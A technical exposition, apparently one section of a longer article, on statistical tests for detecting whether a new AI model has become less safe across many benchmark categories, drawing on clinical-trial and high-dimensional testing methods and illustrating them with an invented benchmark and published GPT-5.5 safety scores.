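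The tests flagged the larger losses, including those of all three models with 4-bit weights and the 2.6-point loss of the Llama model with many weights removed. A software bug probably caused the 39-point drop in one of the 4-bit models.

All of this evidence comes from capability benchmarks with few, large tasks. When the smaller Llama used the 8-bit cache, every task had at least 36 flips, while a category in the invented safety benchmark has one on average. This difference doesn't affect the pooled test, which needs only enough flips in total, but it matters a great deal for the other two tests because they first calculate a result for each category.

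### Weighting by item or by category

The pooled test gives every item the same weight, so a category counts in proportion to its size. MMLU-Pro supplied 48% of the items in the suite Kübler and colleagues used. A safety benchmark can be just as unevenly divided, often because some prompts are easier to write than others, and a developer may not want a category to count more for that reason.

A weighted test replaces the total net loss with

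Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on each item in category i. Given the number of flips, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √Σ wᵢ²(bᵢ + cᵢ). Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives the pooled test. Setting wᵢ to 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of items in the category, gives each category equal weight, as in an average of category scores.

Giving every category equal weight can greatly reduce a test's power. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 items in one category and ten in another, with a 10% flip rate and a 2-point drop in both. The signal-to-noise ratio is 2.0 if items have equal weight but 0.4 if categories do, because the ten-item category then contributes almost all of the noise. Power is greatest when each item's weight is proportional to its category's expected drop divided by its flip rate. If both are the same in every category, all items should have equal weight.

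If the small category covers help with biological weapons and the large one covers rude language, the developer may reasonably accept more noise, and so less power, to give the small category more weight. The weights should then reflect the severity of the harm. The developer has to fix them before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to find weights that hide a regression.

Kübler and colleagues note another practical advantage of item weighting, which is that the pooled p-value does not depend on how the tasks are divided. With equal category weights, splitting hate speech into two categories doubles its influence. All categories in the invented benchmark have ten items, so the two schemes give the same result there.

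### Sum tests from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have also worked on this problem. A trial may measure several outcomes, called endpoints, and a useful treatment may improve all of them a little. O'Brien (1984) introduced tests for comparing such outcomes in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*. Bittman, Romano and colleagues (2009) say the motive for these tests was to focus statistical power on effects that share a direction.

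The simplest of them uses ordinary least squares, or OLS. It assumes that the treatment shifts every endpoint by the same number of standard deviations. The statistic is

OLS = Σ tₖ / √(ΣΣ rₖₗ),

where tₖ is the t-statistic for endpoint k and rₖₗ is the correlation between endpoints k and l. The double sum covers every pair, including each endpoint with itself. Large positive values are evidence of a common improvement, or of a common loss if the analyst reverses the signs.

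In the repeated-suite design, the denominator is the standard deviation of the sum, which depends heavily on the correlation between categories. For 200 uncorrelated categories, it is √200, or about 14. If every pair has a correlation of 0.05, which is too small to notice between two categories, it is about 47. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the noise by more than a factor of three and raise far too many alarms.

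A second version, generalised least squares (GLS), gives less weight to endpoints that are highly correlated with the others. It would be the better choice if the correlations were known, but they have to be estimated from the data, and the formula requires the inverse of the correlation matrix. With 200 categories and ten repetitions, the matrix has no inverse, which is also why Hotelling's test fails. GLS can also give an endpoint a negative weight, so that an improvement on it counts against the treatment. Logan and Tamhane prefer OLS for these reasons in *On O'Brien's OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*.

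Their simulations also show that a sum test relies heavily on effects having a common direction. With four uncorrelated endpoints, OLS detected the treatment in 99% of trials when it improved all four, but in only 26% when it improved just one by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.5 between endpoints, the figures were 81% and 15%.

O'Brien recommended a third version for general use. It replaces the measurements with ranks before adding them up. Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, so they help little when each item's loss can only be −1, 0 or 1.

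When the categories are independent, OLS has the same form as Stouffer's method, which converts each category's p-value into a z-score (the point on the normal curve with that probability above it) and divides the sum of the z-scores by the square root of the number of categories. This works well with large categories, but it fails with exact p-values from categories of ten items. A category without any downward flips has a one-sided p-value of 1, which converts to a z-score of minus infinity and makes the whole sum minus infinity. About 108 of the 200 categories in the invented benchmark would have a p-value of 1 even though the regression is real.

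This problem is easy to fix by summing the standardised losses zᵢ directly, counting categories without flips as zero, and dividing by the square root of the number of categories with at least one flip. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 2.76, compared with 2.83 for the pooled test. With equal category sizes and a uniform loss, the two methods perform almost equally well, so the pooled test is preferable because it is exact and simpler to explain.

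### Many rare side effects

Drug safety trials are a closer parallel because they record many adverse events, most of them rare, and each patient either has an event or does not. Agresti and Klingenberg (2005), in *Multivariate tests comparing binomial probabilities, with application to safety studies for drugs*, began with the side-effect tables in magazine advertisements. These tables list how often each side effect occurred with the drug and with a placebo, much as a system card lists safety scores for two models. The paper develops versions of Hotelling's T² that test all the side effects at once.

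They found that such a test performs much better when it estimates the covariance matrix as if the drug and the placebo had the same rates than when it uses the ordinary sample covariances. But thresholds from large-sample theory were often inadequate for both versions, so they also provided exact permutation tests, which randomly reassign patients to the drug and placebo groups and recalculate the statistic each time.

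In that work, different patients took the drug and the placebo. *Multivariate Extensions of McNemar's Test* (Klingenberg and Agresti, 2006) covers paired data, such as a trial in which the same patients take two different doses, which is like giving two models the same prompts. As in McNemar's original test, pairs with identical responses drop out of the calculation. Klingenberg and Agresti advise using a permutation distribution when there are many variables or when events are rare, as in a detailed safety benchmark.

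Their tests do not apply directly here. Each patient can have any of the side effects, so the tests suit the repeated-suite design but not separate items. They are also quadratic, so a fall in one side effect adds to the statistic just as a rise does. A sum that keeps the signs has more power to detect many small losses in the same direction.

### Reversing the signs of differences

For paired data, a permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores. Each swap reverses the sign of the difference, so statisticians also call this a sign-flip test. If the models are equally safe, the reversed difference was as likely as the observed one. The analyst repeats the random swaps many times and calculates how often the total loss is at least as large as the observed loss.

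With a single safe-or-unsafe score per item, the sign-flip test is equivalent to the pooled McNemar test, since each changed score is equally likely to be a gain or a loss under the null hypothesis. It is more useful when scores can take other values. Kübler and colleagues used it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where each question's score was the average of 24 answers. They reversed the sign of each question's difference as a whole, which avoids counting reruns as new observations. A rerun of the unchanged model gave a pooled p-value of 0.76. Cutting the length of text the model could handle from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens reduced its accuracy by 7 points, and the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest possible with 100,000 random sign patterns.

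An analyst can also reverse the signs of whole categories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI committed to such a test before looking at the outcomes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They compared two forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release, one from simulated conversations and one extrapolated from OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. For each category, they took the difference between the two forecasts' errors, and then went through every possible combination of signs for these differences.

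The nine categories of disallowed content give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 24 of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did, so the p-value was 0.047. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction raised the p-value from 0.006. Their test used forecast errors, but the same procedure works on differences in safety scores.

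### The nine GPT-5.5 scores

A category-level test needs only the published scores, so an outsider can apply it to a system card that does not give item counts. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, the six falls add up to 21.8 percentage points and the three rises to 5.5 points, a net loss of 16.3 points. Giving each of the nine changes a plus or minus sign in every possible combination again produces 512 patterns. A pattern has a net loss of at least 16.3 points if its gains add up to no more than 5.5 points.

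This is true of 55 of the 512 patterns, so the one-sided p-value is 0.107. This is lower than the 0.25 from counting six falls out of nine, because the sign-flip test accounts for the falls being larger than the rises. The result still isn't significant at the 5% level.

The result depends heavily on extremism and hate, which each fell by 7.5 points. Any pattern that counts either as a gain exceeds the limit of 5.5 points. OpenAI attributed the fall in hate to a grading problem. Removing the hate category leaves the same 55 patterns, but out of 256, which doubles the p-value to 0.215. This calculation illustrates the method and is not a finding about GPT-5.5, because an outsider chose the table after seeing it and cannot check whether the categories' scores were independent.

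The example also shows the main limitation of category-level tests, which is that the number of categories sets the smallest possible p-value, however many prompts each category contains. With nine categories the p-value can't be below 1/512, and with four it can't be below 1/16. A test on individual items could use much more information if OpenAI published them.

With 200 categories this limitation disappears. There are too many sign patterns to list, so the analyst draws a random sample of them. The signal-to-noise ratio in the invented benchmark is then about 2.78, barely less than that of the pooled test. The slightly lower ratio can be worth accepting when prompts within a category share a template and therefore tend to flip together. Reversing the sign of a whole category keeps those prompts together, while the pooled test would treat each one as separate evidence.

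### When gains cancel losses

All the sum tests rely on the categories changing in the same direction. Suppose 150 of the 200 categories in the invented benchmark become 2 points less safe and the other 50 become 2 points safer. The signal-to-noise ratio falls from 2.83 to 1.41, and the power of the pooled test falls from 0.88 to about 0.41. If 100 categories lose 2 points and 100 gain 2 points, the expected total change is zero, so adding prompts will not help the pooled test detect the losses.

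When results are added into a total, gains in one category can cancel losses in another. This is harmless if the developer only wants to know whether the model has become less safe on average over these items, but better handling of violent stories does not make up for worse advice to people who are thinking about suicide.

Gains on some tasks may have hidden real losses on others when Kübler and colleagues tested a version of the smaller Llama with 8-bit weights. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 17 items flipped down and 4 flipped up. Three other tasks also had more downward than upward flips, for a combined net loss of 57 items over the four tasks. The remaining two tasks had a net gain of 29 items, mostly on MMLU-Pro, which cancelled half of the loss. The pooled p-value was 0.21, while Fisher's method, in which a gain cannot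 subtract from the evidence of a loss elsewhere, gave 0.013. With three tests on each of 17 versions, the Fisher result could well be a false alarm, but the pooled p-value would have been just as high if the losses were real.

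## How are changes detected when some categories improve and others worsen?

Squaring each category's change before adding the changes together stops gains from cancelling losses. If one category loses three items and another gains three, the total change is zero, but the sum of squares is 9 + 9 = 18. However, squares can't be negative, so chance flips add to the sum even when the model has not changed. A sum-of-squares test therefore has to subtract the amount expected from chance alone.

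### Subtracting the chance part

Bai and Saranadasa's replacement for Hotelling's T² is the simplest version. They wrote it for two separate groups. With n paired loss vectors that have average x̄ and sample covariance matrix S, it becomes

x̄ᵀx̄ − tr(S) / n,

where tr(S), the trace of S, is the sum of the categories' sample variances. If δₖ is the true loss in category k, the expected value of this statistic is Σδₖ², which is zero when no category has changed. For a test of size 5%, the power is approximately

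Φ(−1.645 + n Σδₖ² / √(2 tr(Γ²))),

where Γ is the true covariance matrix and tr(Γ²) is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Bai and Saranadasa's proof requires that p grows no faster than n and that the changes are small compared with the noise. It also rules out a dominant direction of variation, which would exist if a few weighted sums of the categories accounted for most of the noise.

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, removed the limit on p. They wanted to test sets of genes, where p can be far larger than n, and they traced the limit to one part of the statistic. The squared length of an average contains the product of every loss vector with every other, and also the product of each vector with itself. A vector's product with itself is its squared length, so it is positive whether or not the model has changed.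 Chen and Qin left these products out, which for paired data gives

Σ xᵢᵀxⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i and j with i ≠ j.

This kind of average, taken over all pairs of different observations, is a U-statistic. It has the same expected value, Σδₖ², and the same power formula. The number of categories can be any size relative to n, as long as tr(Γ⁴) / tr(Γ²)² approaches zero. That ratio measures how far a few directions dominate the noise. For 200 categories of equal variance, it is 0.005 if they are uncorrelated, 0.16 if every pair has a correlation of 0.05, and 0.99 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The condition is easy to meet with separate items but can fail badly in a repeated-suite design. The proof still applies only when n is large, and ten items per category is too few.

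For paired data, the two statistics are algebraically identical, because subtracting tr(S)/n removes exactly the products that Chen and Qin leave out. The statistics differ only for two separate groups of unequal size, though the tests also estimate the noise differently. Chen and Qin's form is more convenient here because it can be written directly in terms of flips.

### Pairs of flips that agree

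With safe-or-unsafe scores, each item's loss is 1, −1 or 0. The product of two items' losses is 1 if both flipped in the same direction, −1 if they flipped in opposite directions, and 0 if either did not flip. An item's product with itself is 1 if it flipped and 0 otherwise, so these products add up to m, the number of flips in the category. Removing them from the squared net loss leaves a contribution of

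(b − c)² − m,

where b and c are again the downward and upward flips. The possible values for small m are:

| Flips in the category | All in the same direction | One against the rest | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 0 | | |
| 2 | +2 | | −2 |
| 3 | +6 | −2 | |
| 4 | +12 | 0 | −4 |

Each category's contribution is twice the number of pairs of flips that agree minus twice the number that disagree. A category with m flips has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Under the null hypothesis, each pair is equally likely to agree or disagree, and different pairs are uncorrelated, so the contribution has mean zero and variance 2m(m − 1), given m. The test adds the contributions over all categories and divides the total by √Σ2m(m − 1).

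A category with fewer than two flips contributes nothing, because at least two are needed to check whether flips go in the same direction. This is true of any test that treats upward and downward changes alike, because it can't distinguish a single upward flip from a single downward one.

The test multiplies together only items in the same category, so the order of the prompts within a category does not matter. It therefore suits separate items, even though Chen and Qin developed it for vectors. Categories can also have different numbers of items.

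*Asymptotically Independent U-Statistics in High-Dimensional Testing* (2018) places this test and the plain sum in one family of statistics. Each statistic raises every change to the same power and estimates the total, using the first power for the plain sum and the second for the sum of squares. The third power would keep the sign of each change, but estimating it from flips requires sets of three in the same category. The invented benchmark has only 24 such triples on average, compared with 90 pairs and 200 single flips.

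### What happens without the subtraction

An analyst might add up (b − c)² across categories and compare the total with its expected value for an unchanged model. In the invented benchmark, that value is 200, the expected number of flips. The regression raises the expected total only to 207.

Keeping the self-products gives the total a standard deviation of about 23, compared with 19 for the corrected sum, because the number of flips is random. More seriously, the total rises with the flip rate even if safety does not change. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate would be about 238. If the true rate were 12%, with flips evenly balanced between up and down, the total would average 240 and the test would raise a false alarm about half the time. A developer could cause this by sampling answers with more randomness. Subtracting m avoids this problem because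 m is the observed number of flips in each category.

### A weak test for a small shared loss

The sum-of-squares test performs poorly on the invented benchmark. Only about 53 of the 200 categories have two or more flips, and these contain about 90 pairs of flips. With 60% of flips going down, both flips in a pair go in the same direction with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. We therefore expect about 47 pairs that agree and 43 that disagree, compared with 45 of each if nothing had changed.

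The general formula for equal categories is

signal-to-noise ratio = √(p n(n − 1) / 2) × δ² / f,

where f is again the flip rate. This gives √9,000 × 0.0004 / 0.1, or about 0.38. By the normal approximation the power is about 0.10, barely above the false alarm rate of 0.05. The pooled test has a power of 0.88 on the same data.

When the losses share a direction, the sum-of-squares test loses a lot of power by discarding that information. The pooled test has to detect a 60–40 split among 200 flips, while the sum-of-squares test has to detect a 52–48 split among 90 pairs, because squaring makes a small imbalance much smaller. *Test for a Mean Vector with Fixed or Divergent Dimension* (2014) makes the same comparison in general terms. Its test uses the plain sum of the coordinates and can be much more powerful than Bai and Saranadasa's, but it needs different weights when the sum of the changes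 is close to zero.

### Large changes in both directions

The comparison reverses when categories change by large amounts in opposite directions. Suppose 20% of items flip in each category, and 100 categories lose 10 percentage points while the other 100 gain 10. In a losing category, 15% of items flip down and 5% flip up, and a gaining category has the opposite pattern. The expected total change is zero, so the pooled test has no signal to detect.

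The higher flip rate produces about 360 pairs within categories. In both kinds of category, a pair agrees with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so we expect 225 agreeing pairs and 135 disagreeing ones. The expected difference is 90 and its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is 19, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.7 and power of about 0.99. No single category would show the change, because each one moves by an average of one item in ten.

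However, the sum-of-squares test needs large changes, because its signal depends on the square of each change. Halving every change to 5 points at the same flip rate cuts the ratio to 1.2 and the power to about 0.32. If 100 categories lose 2 points and 100 gain 2 points, with 10% of items flipping, the ratio is back to 0.38. With ten items per category, neither test has a reasonable chance of detecting small losses that small gains cancel.

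### Why squares are a natural choice

*Testing Against a High Dimensional Alternative* (Goeman, van de Geer and van Houwelingen, 2006) derives a sum of squares by a different argument. It presents a global test for whether a large group of variables, such as genes, has any relation to an outcome. The test treats the variables' effects as random draws with an average of zero and an unknown variance, so hundreds of unknown effects are replaced by a single number, the variance, which is tested against zero. Feng, Jiang and colleagues list it among the sum-type tests for regression.

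The same idea works for flips. Let rᵢ be the imbalance in category i, meaning the probability that a flip goes down minus the probability that it goes up. Suppose the imbalances vary randomly around zero with variance τ², and the null hypothesis is that τ² = 0. The standard way to test for a small departure is a score test, which measures how quickly the likelihood of the data rises as τ² moves away from zero. For one category the log-likelihood is b ln(1 + rᵢ) + c ln(1 − rᵢ), apart from a constant. At rᵢ = 0 its first derivative is b − c and its second is −m, and the score for τ² is half of the first derivative squared plus the second derivative:

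½[(b − c)² − m].

Apart from the factor of one half, this is the contribution derived from Chen and Qin's test. The sum of squares therefore suits an analyst who expects small changes but doesn't know their direction. A developer worried about a general loss of safety has a particular direction in mind, so it is wrong to assume that the changes average zero.

### Allowing for differences in noise

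The plain sum of squares gives a noisy category more influence than a quiet one. A net loss of three items is more surprising in a category where items rarely flip than in one where they flip often, but both add 9 before the subtraction. Srivastava and Du (2008) dealt with this in *A Test for the Mean Vector with Fewer Observations than the Dimension* by dividing each squared average by the category's own sample variance. For paired data, the statistic is

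[Σtₖ² − p(n − 1)/(n − 3)] / √(2[tr(R̂²) − p²/(n − 1)]),

where tₖ is the t-statistic for category k and R̂ is the sample correlation matrix. The result does not change if the analyst rescales a category, for example from a rate to a percentage.

The test assumes normally distributed data, correlations that are not too strong, and an n that grows faster than √p. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the power of a closely related test by Srivastava, Katayama and Kano. In paired form it is

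Φ(−1.645 + n Σ(δₖ²/σₖ²) / √(2 tr(R²))),

where σₖ² is the true variance of category k and R the true correlation matrix. This is Bai and Saranadasa's formula with every change measured in standard deviations.

The correction for normal data, 257 for 200 categories with ten items each, does not suit flips. A category with a single flip always has a squared t-statistic of 1. If the analyst counts categories without flips as zero, the sum for an unchanged model in the invented benchmark averages only about 138. With a correction of 257, the test would almost never raise an alarm, even for a substantial regression.

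Park and Ayyala (2013), whose test Feng also describes, instead remove the bias by estimating the variances for each pair of observations from the remaining n − 2. This method also fails when flips are rare. In the invented benchmark, the other eight items in a category contain no flip 43% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero.

Hu, Tong and Genton (2017), in *Diagonal Likelihood Ratio Test for Equality of Mean Vectors in High-Dimensional Data*, derived a version for very small samples. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the data fit the null hypothesis with how well they fit the best alternative. With a diagonal covariance matrix, meaning no correlations, the comparison leads to

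n Σ ln(1 + tₖ² / (n − 1)).

The logarithm limits the effect of a category whose t-statistic is large only because its estimated variance happens to be very small. With ten observations, a t-statistic of 5 adds 25 to a sum of squares but only 13 to the logarithmic sum. For 200 independent, normally distributed categories, the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about 33 for the sum of squares and 23 for the logarithmic sum.

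Hu and colleagues also proved that their statistic approaches a normal distribution as p grows while n stays fixed, which is how a benchmark with ten items per category grows. The power is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + n Σ(δₖ²/σₖ²) / (τ₁√p)),

where τ₁√p is the standard deviation of the sum under the null hypothesis, though the proof of this formula requires p to grow more slowly than n². The test allows some correlation, provided that it fades between categories that are far apart in the list. Feng, Jiang and colleagues object to conditions of this kind because the order is often arbitrary. In an alphabetical list of stocks, for example, Apple and Microsoft are far apart but strongly correlated. Separate items avoid this problem, but the data still have to be normal, so the test is better suited to averages over many answers than to single flips.

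For flips, the simplest rescaled test divides each contribution by m. This gives

(b − c)² / (b + c) − 1

for every category with at least one flip. The first term is McNemar's chi-squared statistic, so the test adds up the McNemar statistics and subtracts the number of categories that had flips. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is exactly zero.

When all categories flip equally often, dividing by m makes little difference: the signal-to-noise ratio in the invented benchmark is 0.37 instead of 0.38. When flip rates differ, dividing by m helps, but less than dividing by the true flip rates would. Suppose half the categories flip on 20% of items and half on 5%, and every category improves or worsens by 4 points. The plain sum of squares has a ratio of 1.0, and the sum of McNemar statistics has a ratio of 1.2. Dividing by the true flip rates would give 1.9. Ten items are too few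 to show how often a category flips, so a developer can get most of the benefit only with good estimates from earlier comparisons.

### An alarm that means improvement

A sum-of-squares test raises an alarm for any large change, including an improvement. If all 200 categories became 10 points safer, with 20% of items flipping, its signal-to-noise ratio would be 4.7, the same as in the mixed example. This is a serious defect in a release test, because it would flag the safer models that developers want to produce.

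A simple remedy is to square only the losses. Fogarty (2026), in *Gaussian comparison above the median*, lists this among the standard one-sided statistics:

Σ max(0, wᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the estimated loss in category i. For flips, wᵢ can be the net loss b − c. Under the null hypothesis, max(0, b − c)² has an expected value of m/2 and a variance of 5m²/4 − m, given m. An analyst can obtain a p-value by simulating coin tosses, as in the max-drop test. A category that has truly improved makes an alarm less likely, so the false alarm rate stays below the stated level whenever no category has become less safe.

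Single flips count again in this version, because a lone downward flip adds 1 and a lone upward flip adds nothing. These are the signal-to-noise ratios in the three examples:

| Test | All 200 lose 2 points (10% flip) | 100 lose 10 points, 100 gain 10 (20% flip) | All 200 gain 10 points (20% flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.8 | 0 | −10 |
| Sum of squares | 0.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Squares of losses only | 2.3 | 2.8 | −4.9 |

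A test that squares only the losses has a power of about 0.76 in the first example and 0.89 in the second, by the normal approximation. Both figures are probably a few percentage points too high, because a real regression also makes the statistic more variable. The test still works well for a developer who does not know which situation to expect, because it loses only a little power against a shared loss and keeps most of its power when large gains offset large losses.

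The gains still offset part of the losses. An unchanged category would have some downward flips by chance, which add to the sum, but an improved category adds less. In the mixed example, the 100 losing categories raise the expected total by 167 and the 100 gaining categories lower it by 77. If the gaining categories had shown no net change, with the same number of flips, the ratio would have been 5.3 instead of 2.8.

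The sum of squared losses can also be tested on published scores, unlike the ordinary sum of squares. Reversing the sign of a category's change leaves its square unchanged, so a category-level sign-flip test on the ordinary sum of squares always gives a p-value of 1. Reversing signs does change the sum when only losses are counted. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5, the squares of the six losses add up to 127.7, and 60 of the 512 sign patterns give at least that much, so the p-value is 0.117. This is close to the 0.107 from the plain sum, and it has the same weaknesses.

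### Likelihood ratio tests for losses only

Statisticians derived the same statistic much earlier by restricting a likelihood ratio test. *A Multivariate Analogue of the One-Sided Test* (Kudo, 1963) tests whether several averages are all zero against the alternative that none is negative and at least one is positive. The test compares the fit of "no change" with the fit of the best explanation that contains no gains. If the categories are independent and each wᵢ has a standard deviation of 1, the best explanation is the observed changes with every gain set to zero, so the statistic is the sum of the squared losses.

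The null distribution of this sum depends on how many categories happen to show a loss. With k observed losses, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Since k is random, the overall distribution is a mixture, called chi-bar-squared. For two independent categories, the probability of no losses is 1/4, of one loss 1/2, and of two losses 1/4. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 4.23, compared with 5.99 for the ordinary sum of two squares. This lower threshold is one source of the extra power. *Constrained High Dimensional Statistical Inference* (2019) also finds that when an effect cannot be negative, a test that uses this fact has more power than one that ignores it.

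For 200 independent categories under the null hypothesis, the number of losses follows a binomial distribution centred on 100, and the statistic has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 16. *High dimensional asymptotics of likelihood ratio tests in the Gaussian sequence model* (Han, Sen and Shen, 2020) proves that such statistics become approximately normal in high dimensions. The result covers any restriction that forms a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The approximation error is at most 8/√d, where d is the statistic's mean under the null hypothesis. Here d = 100, so the bound is 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible error, which guarantees very little. The actual error is much smaller, but simulating the threshold is safer and takes little work.

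Han and colleagues also give a power formula, Φ(−1.645 + Δ/σ), where Δ is the increase in the statistic's expected value and σ is its standard deviation under the null hypothesis. If a category's loss is θ standard deviations, its part of Δ is approximately

0.8θ + θ²/2

for small θ. A gain makes θ negative. The first term therefore behaves like the pooled test, in which gains cancel losses, and the second like the sum of squares. When θ is 0.2, as in the invented benchmark, the first term is eight times as large as the second. The power consequently depends on the pattern of the changes as well as on Σθ². Han and colleagues show that the test can detect many changes far smaller than the usual worst-case theory suggests, and a small loss shared by every category is the most favourable case.

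Correlated categories are much harder to handle because the probability of each number of losses then depends on the whole covariance matrix and has no simple formula beyond a few categories. *One-Sided Testing Problems in Multivariate Analysis* (Perlman, 1969) extends the test to an unknown covariance matrix, but its statistic requires inverting the sample covariance matrix, which is impossible with ten repetitions and 200 categories.

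Adjusting for correlation can also produce absurd results. Suppose two categories have a correlation of 0.9, and both improve, one by 3 standard deviations and the other by 5. The restricted likelihood ratio statistic is 11.8, while the 5% threshold is at most 5.14 whatever the correlation, so the test raises an alarm even though both categories became safer. This happens because a gain of 5 in one category predicts a gain of 4.5 in the other, and the test treats the shortfall between 4.5 and the observed 3 as a loss. The test compares "no change" only with a loss, so a large improvement fits neither hypothesis and can still lead the test to reject "no change".

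Summing the squared losses without adjusting for correlation avoids that result, because the total is always zero when both categories improve. The correlations then affect only the threshold, and Fogarty shows that an analyst can set it without knowing them exactly. If the estimates are normally distributed, the analyst can use any covariance matrix that gives every weighted sum of the estimates at least as much variance as the true matrix does. The false alarm rate then stays at or below the stated level, provided that level is under 50%. Anderson (1955) had proved this only for symmetric statistics, such as the ordinary sum of squares.

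Such overestimates tend to arise when a developer cares only about the exact prompts in the benchmark, because the usual variance estimate also includes the data noise. Fogarty's theorem makes an overestimate safe to use in a one-sided test, though the test loses some power. But the theorem does not provide the estimate, and ten repetitions are still too few to find a reliable upper limit for the covariances of 200 categories.

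## What if only some categories got worse, or nobody knows how many?

A sum over all categories includes the noise from every category, even if only a few changed. Suppose five of 200 categories get worse by 3 standard deviations each and the rest stay the same. The sum has an expected value of 15 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Using normal approximations, a test on the sum has a power of only about 0.28, while a test on the single worst category has a power of about 0.86.

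### The largest loss

A maximum test uses only the category with the largest standardised change. Cai, Liu and Xia proposed the best-known version in 2014, for comparing two groups. Feng, Jiang and colleagues use a one-sample form, which suits paired data:

M = max tₖ², taken over all p categories,

where tₖ is again the t-statistic for category k. If no category has changed and strong correlations are rare, M − 2 log p + log log p approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. The probability of a value of at most x is

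exp(−e^(−x/2) / √π).

For a 5% false alarm rate, x is 4.80. With 200 categories, M then has to exceed 13.7, so at least one category has to change by more than 3.7 standard deviations. Most of this threshold comes from the term 2 log p, so √(2 log p) is a common rule of thumb for the largest deviation expected by chance among p unchanged categories. It is about 3.3 standard deviations for 200 categories and only 3.9 for 2,000.

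Squaring treats gains and losses alike. A developer who worries only about losses can use the largest loss instead, which lowers the exact threshold for 200 independent normal scores from 3.66 to 3.47. This hardly helps in the invented benchmark, where a signal of 0.2 in every category raises the largest score by only 0.2. The power is about 0.10 by the normal approximation.

Even that approximation is unreliable with ten items per category. The Gumbel result requires log p to be much smaller than the cube root of n, but here log p is 5.3 and the cube root of n is 2.2. If the scores were normally distributed, t-statistics from ten observations would exceed 3.7 so often that the test would raise a false alarm about 62% of the time. With flips, the test would never raise an alarm, because a category must reach 3.47 and even ten downward flips out of ten give a standardised loss (b − c)/√(b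 + c) of only √10, or 3.16. Simulating coin tosses, as in the max-drop test, avoids both errors.

For correlated data, Cai, Liu and Xia first multiply the scores by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Zhang (2015), in *Testing High Dimensional Mean Under Sparsity*, shows that the resulting test is the likelihood ratio test against a change in exactly one variable. In one of his examples, with 200 variables and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, the multiplication turns four non-zero changes into twelve and makes them larger. Ten repetitions of a 200-category suite are too few to estimate the inverse covariance matrix well, and if the categories use separate items, their scores have no correlations to exploit.

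### Counting small p-values

If five of 200 categories each lost 2.5 standard deviations, all five would stay below the threshold of a maximum test. But an unchanged model would produce five or more such losses less than 1% of the time. The higher criticism test uses this kind of evidence.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story in his 1976 class notes about a young psychologist. The psychologist was proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests, but at the 5% level chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results itself, by subtracting the expected fraction from the observed one and dividing by the standard deviation:

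√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95) = −0.44.

A value of 2 or more would be evidence that something had changed.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, apply this calculation at every significance level up to a limit. The analyst sorts the categories' p-values from smallest to largest and writes π₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th. If nothing has changed, we expect a fraction π₍ᵢ₎ of all the p-values to be that small. The observed fraction is i/p, so the standardised excess is

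HCᵢ = √p × (i/p − π₍ᵢ₎) / √(π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎)).

The test statistic is the largest HCᵢ, usually among the smallest tenth or half of the p-values.

For example, suppose the smallest of 200 p-values is 0.0005 and the tenth smallest is 0.01. No category passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. But we would expect only two p-values of 0.01 or less by chance, and there are ten, so HC₁₀ is 5.7.

Donoho and Jin prove that in very large problems the statistic for unchanged data is close to √(2 log log p), which is 1.8 for 200 categories. However, HC₁, which depends only on the smallest p-value, exceeds 4.2 in about 5% of unchanged data sets. They therefore recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/p, which they found works better in samples of moderate size. For either version, simulating the threshold is safer than using this formula.

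### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also describe how large a sparse change must be before any test can detect it. In their model, p^(1−β) of p independent normal scores shift upwards by √(2r log p) standard deviations, so β measures how rare the changes are and r how strong. As p grows, the best tests make almost no errors if r is above a certain boundary, and every test is useless if r is below it. The boundary, which the mathematician Yuri Ingster had derived earlier, is

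- r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

These formulas become simpler if k is the number of affected categories. The required shift is √(log(p/k²)) standard deviations when k is between p^(1/4) and √p, and √(2 log p) − √(2 log k) when k is smaller. Higher criticism reaches this boundary without any information about k or the size of the shift. A maximum test needs the shift in the second formula throughout. For 200 categories, the two boundaries are:

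| Affected categories | Shift needed by higher criticism | Shift needed by a maximum test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Higher criticism therefore has an advantage when roughly 4 to 14 categories out of 200 have changed. For weak shifts, this advantage comes from counting the scores beyond twice the shift, which is better evidence than the number near the shift itself. Few affected categories score that high, but unaffected ones almost never do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which many researchers use to control the share of false discoveries, compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/p. As a test of whether anything changed, it has the same boundary as the maximum test.

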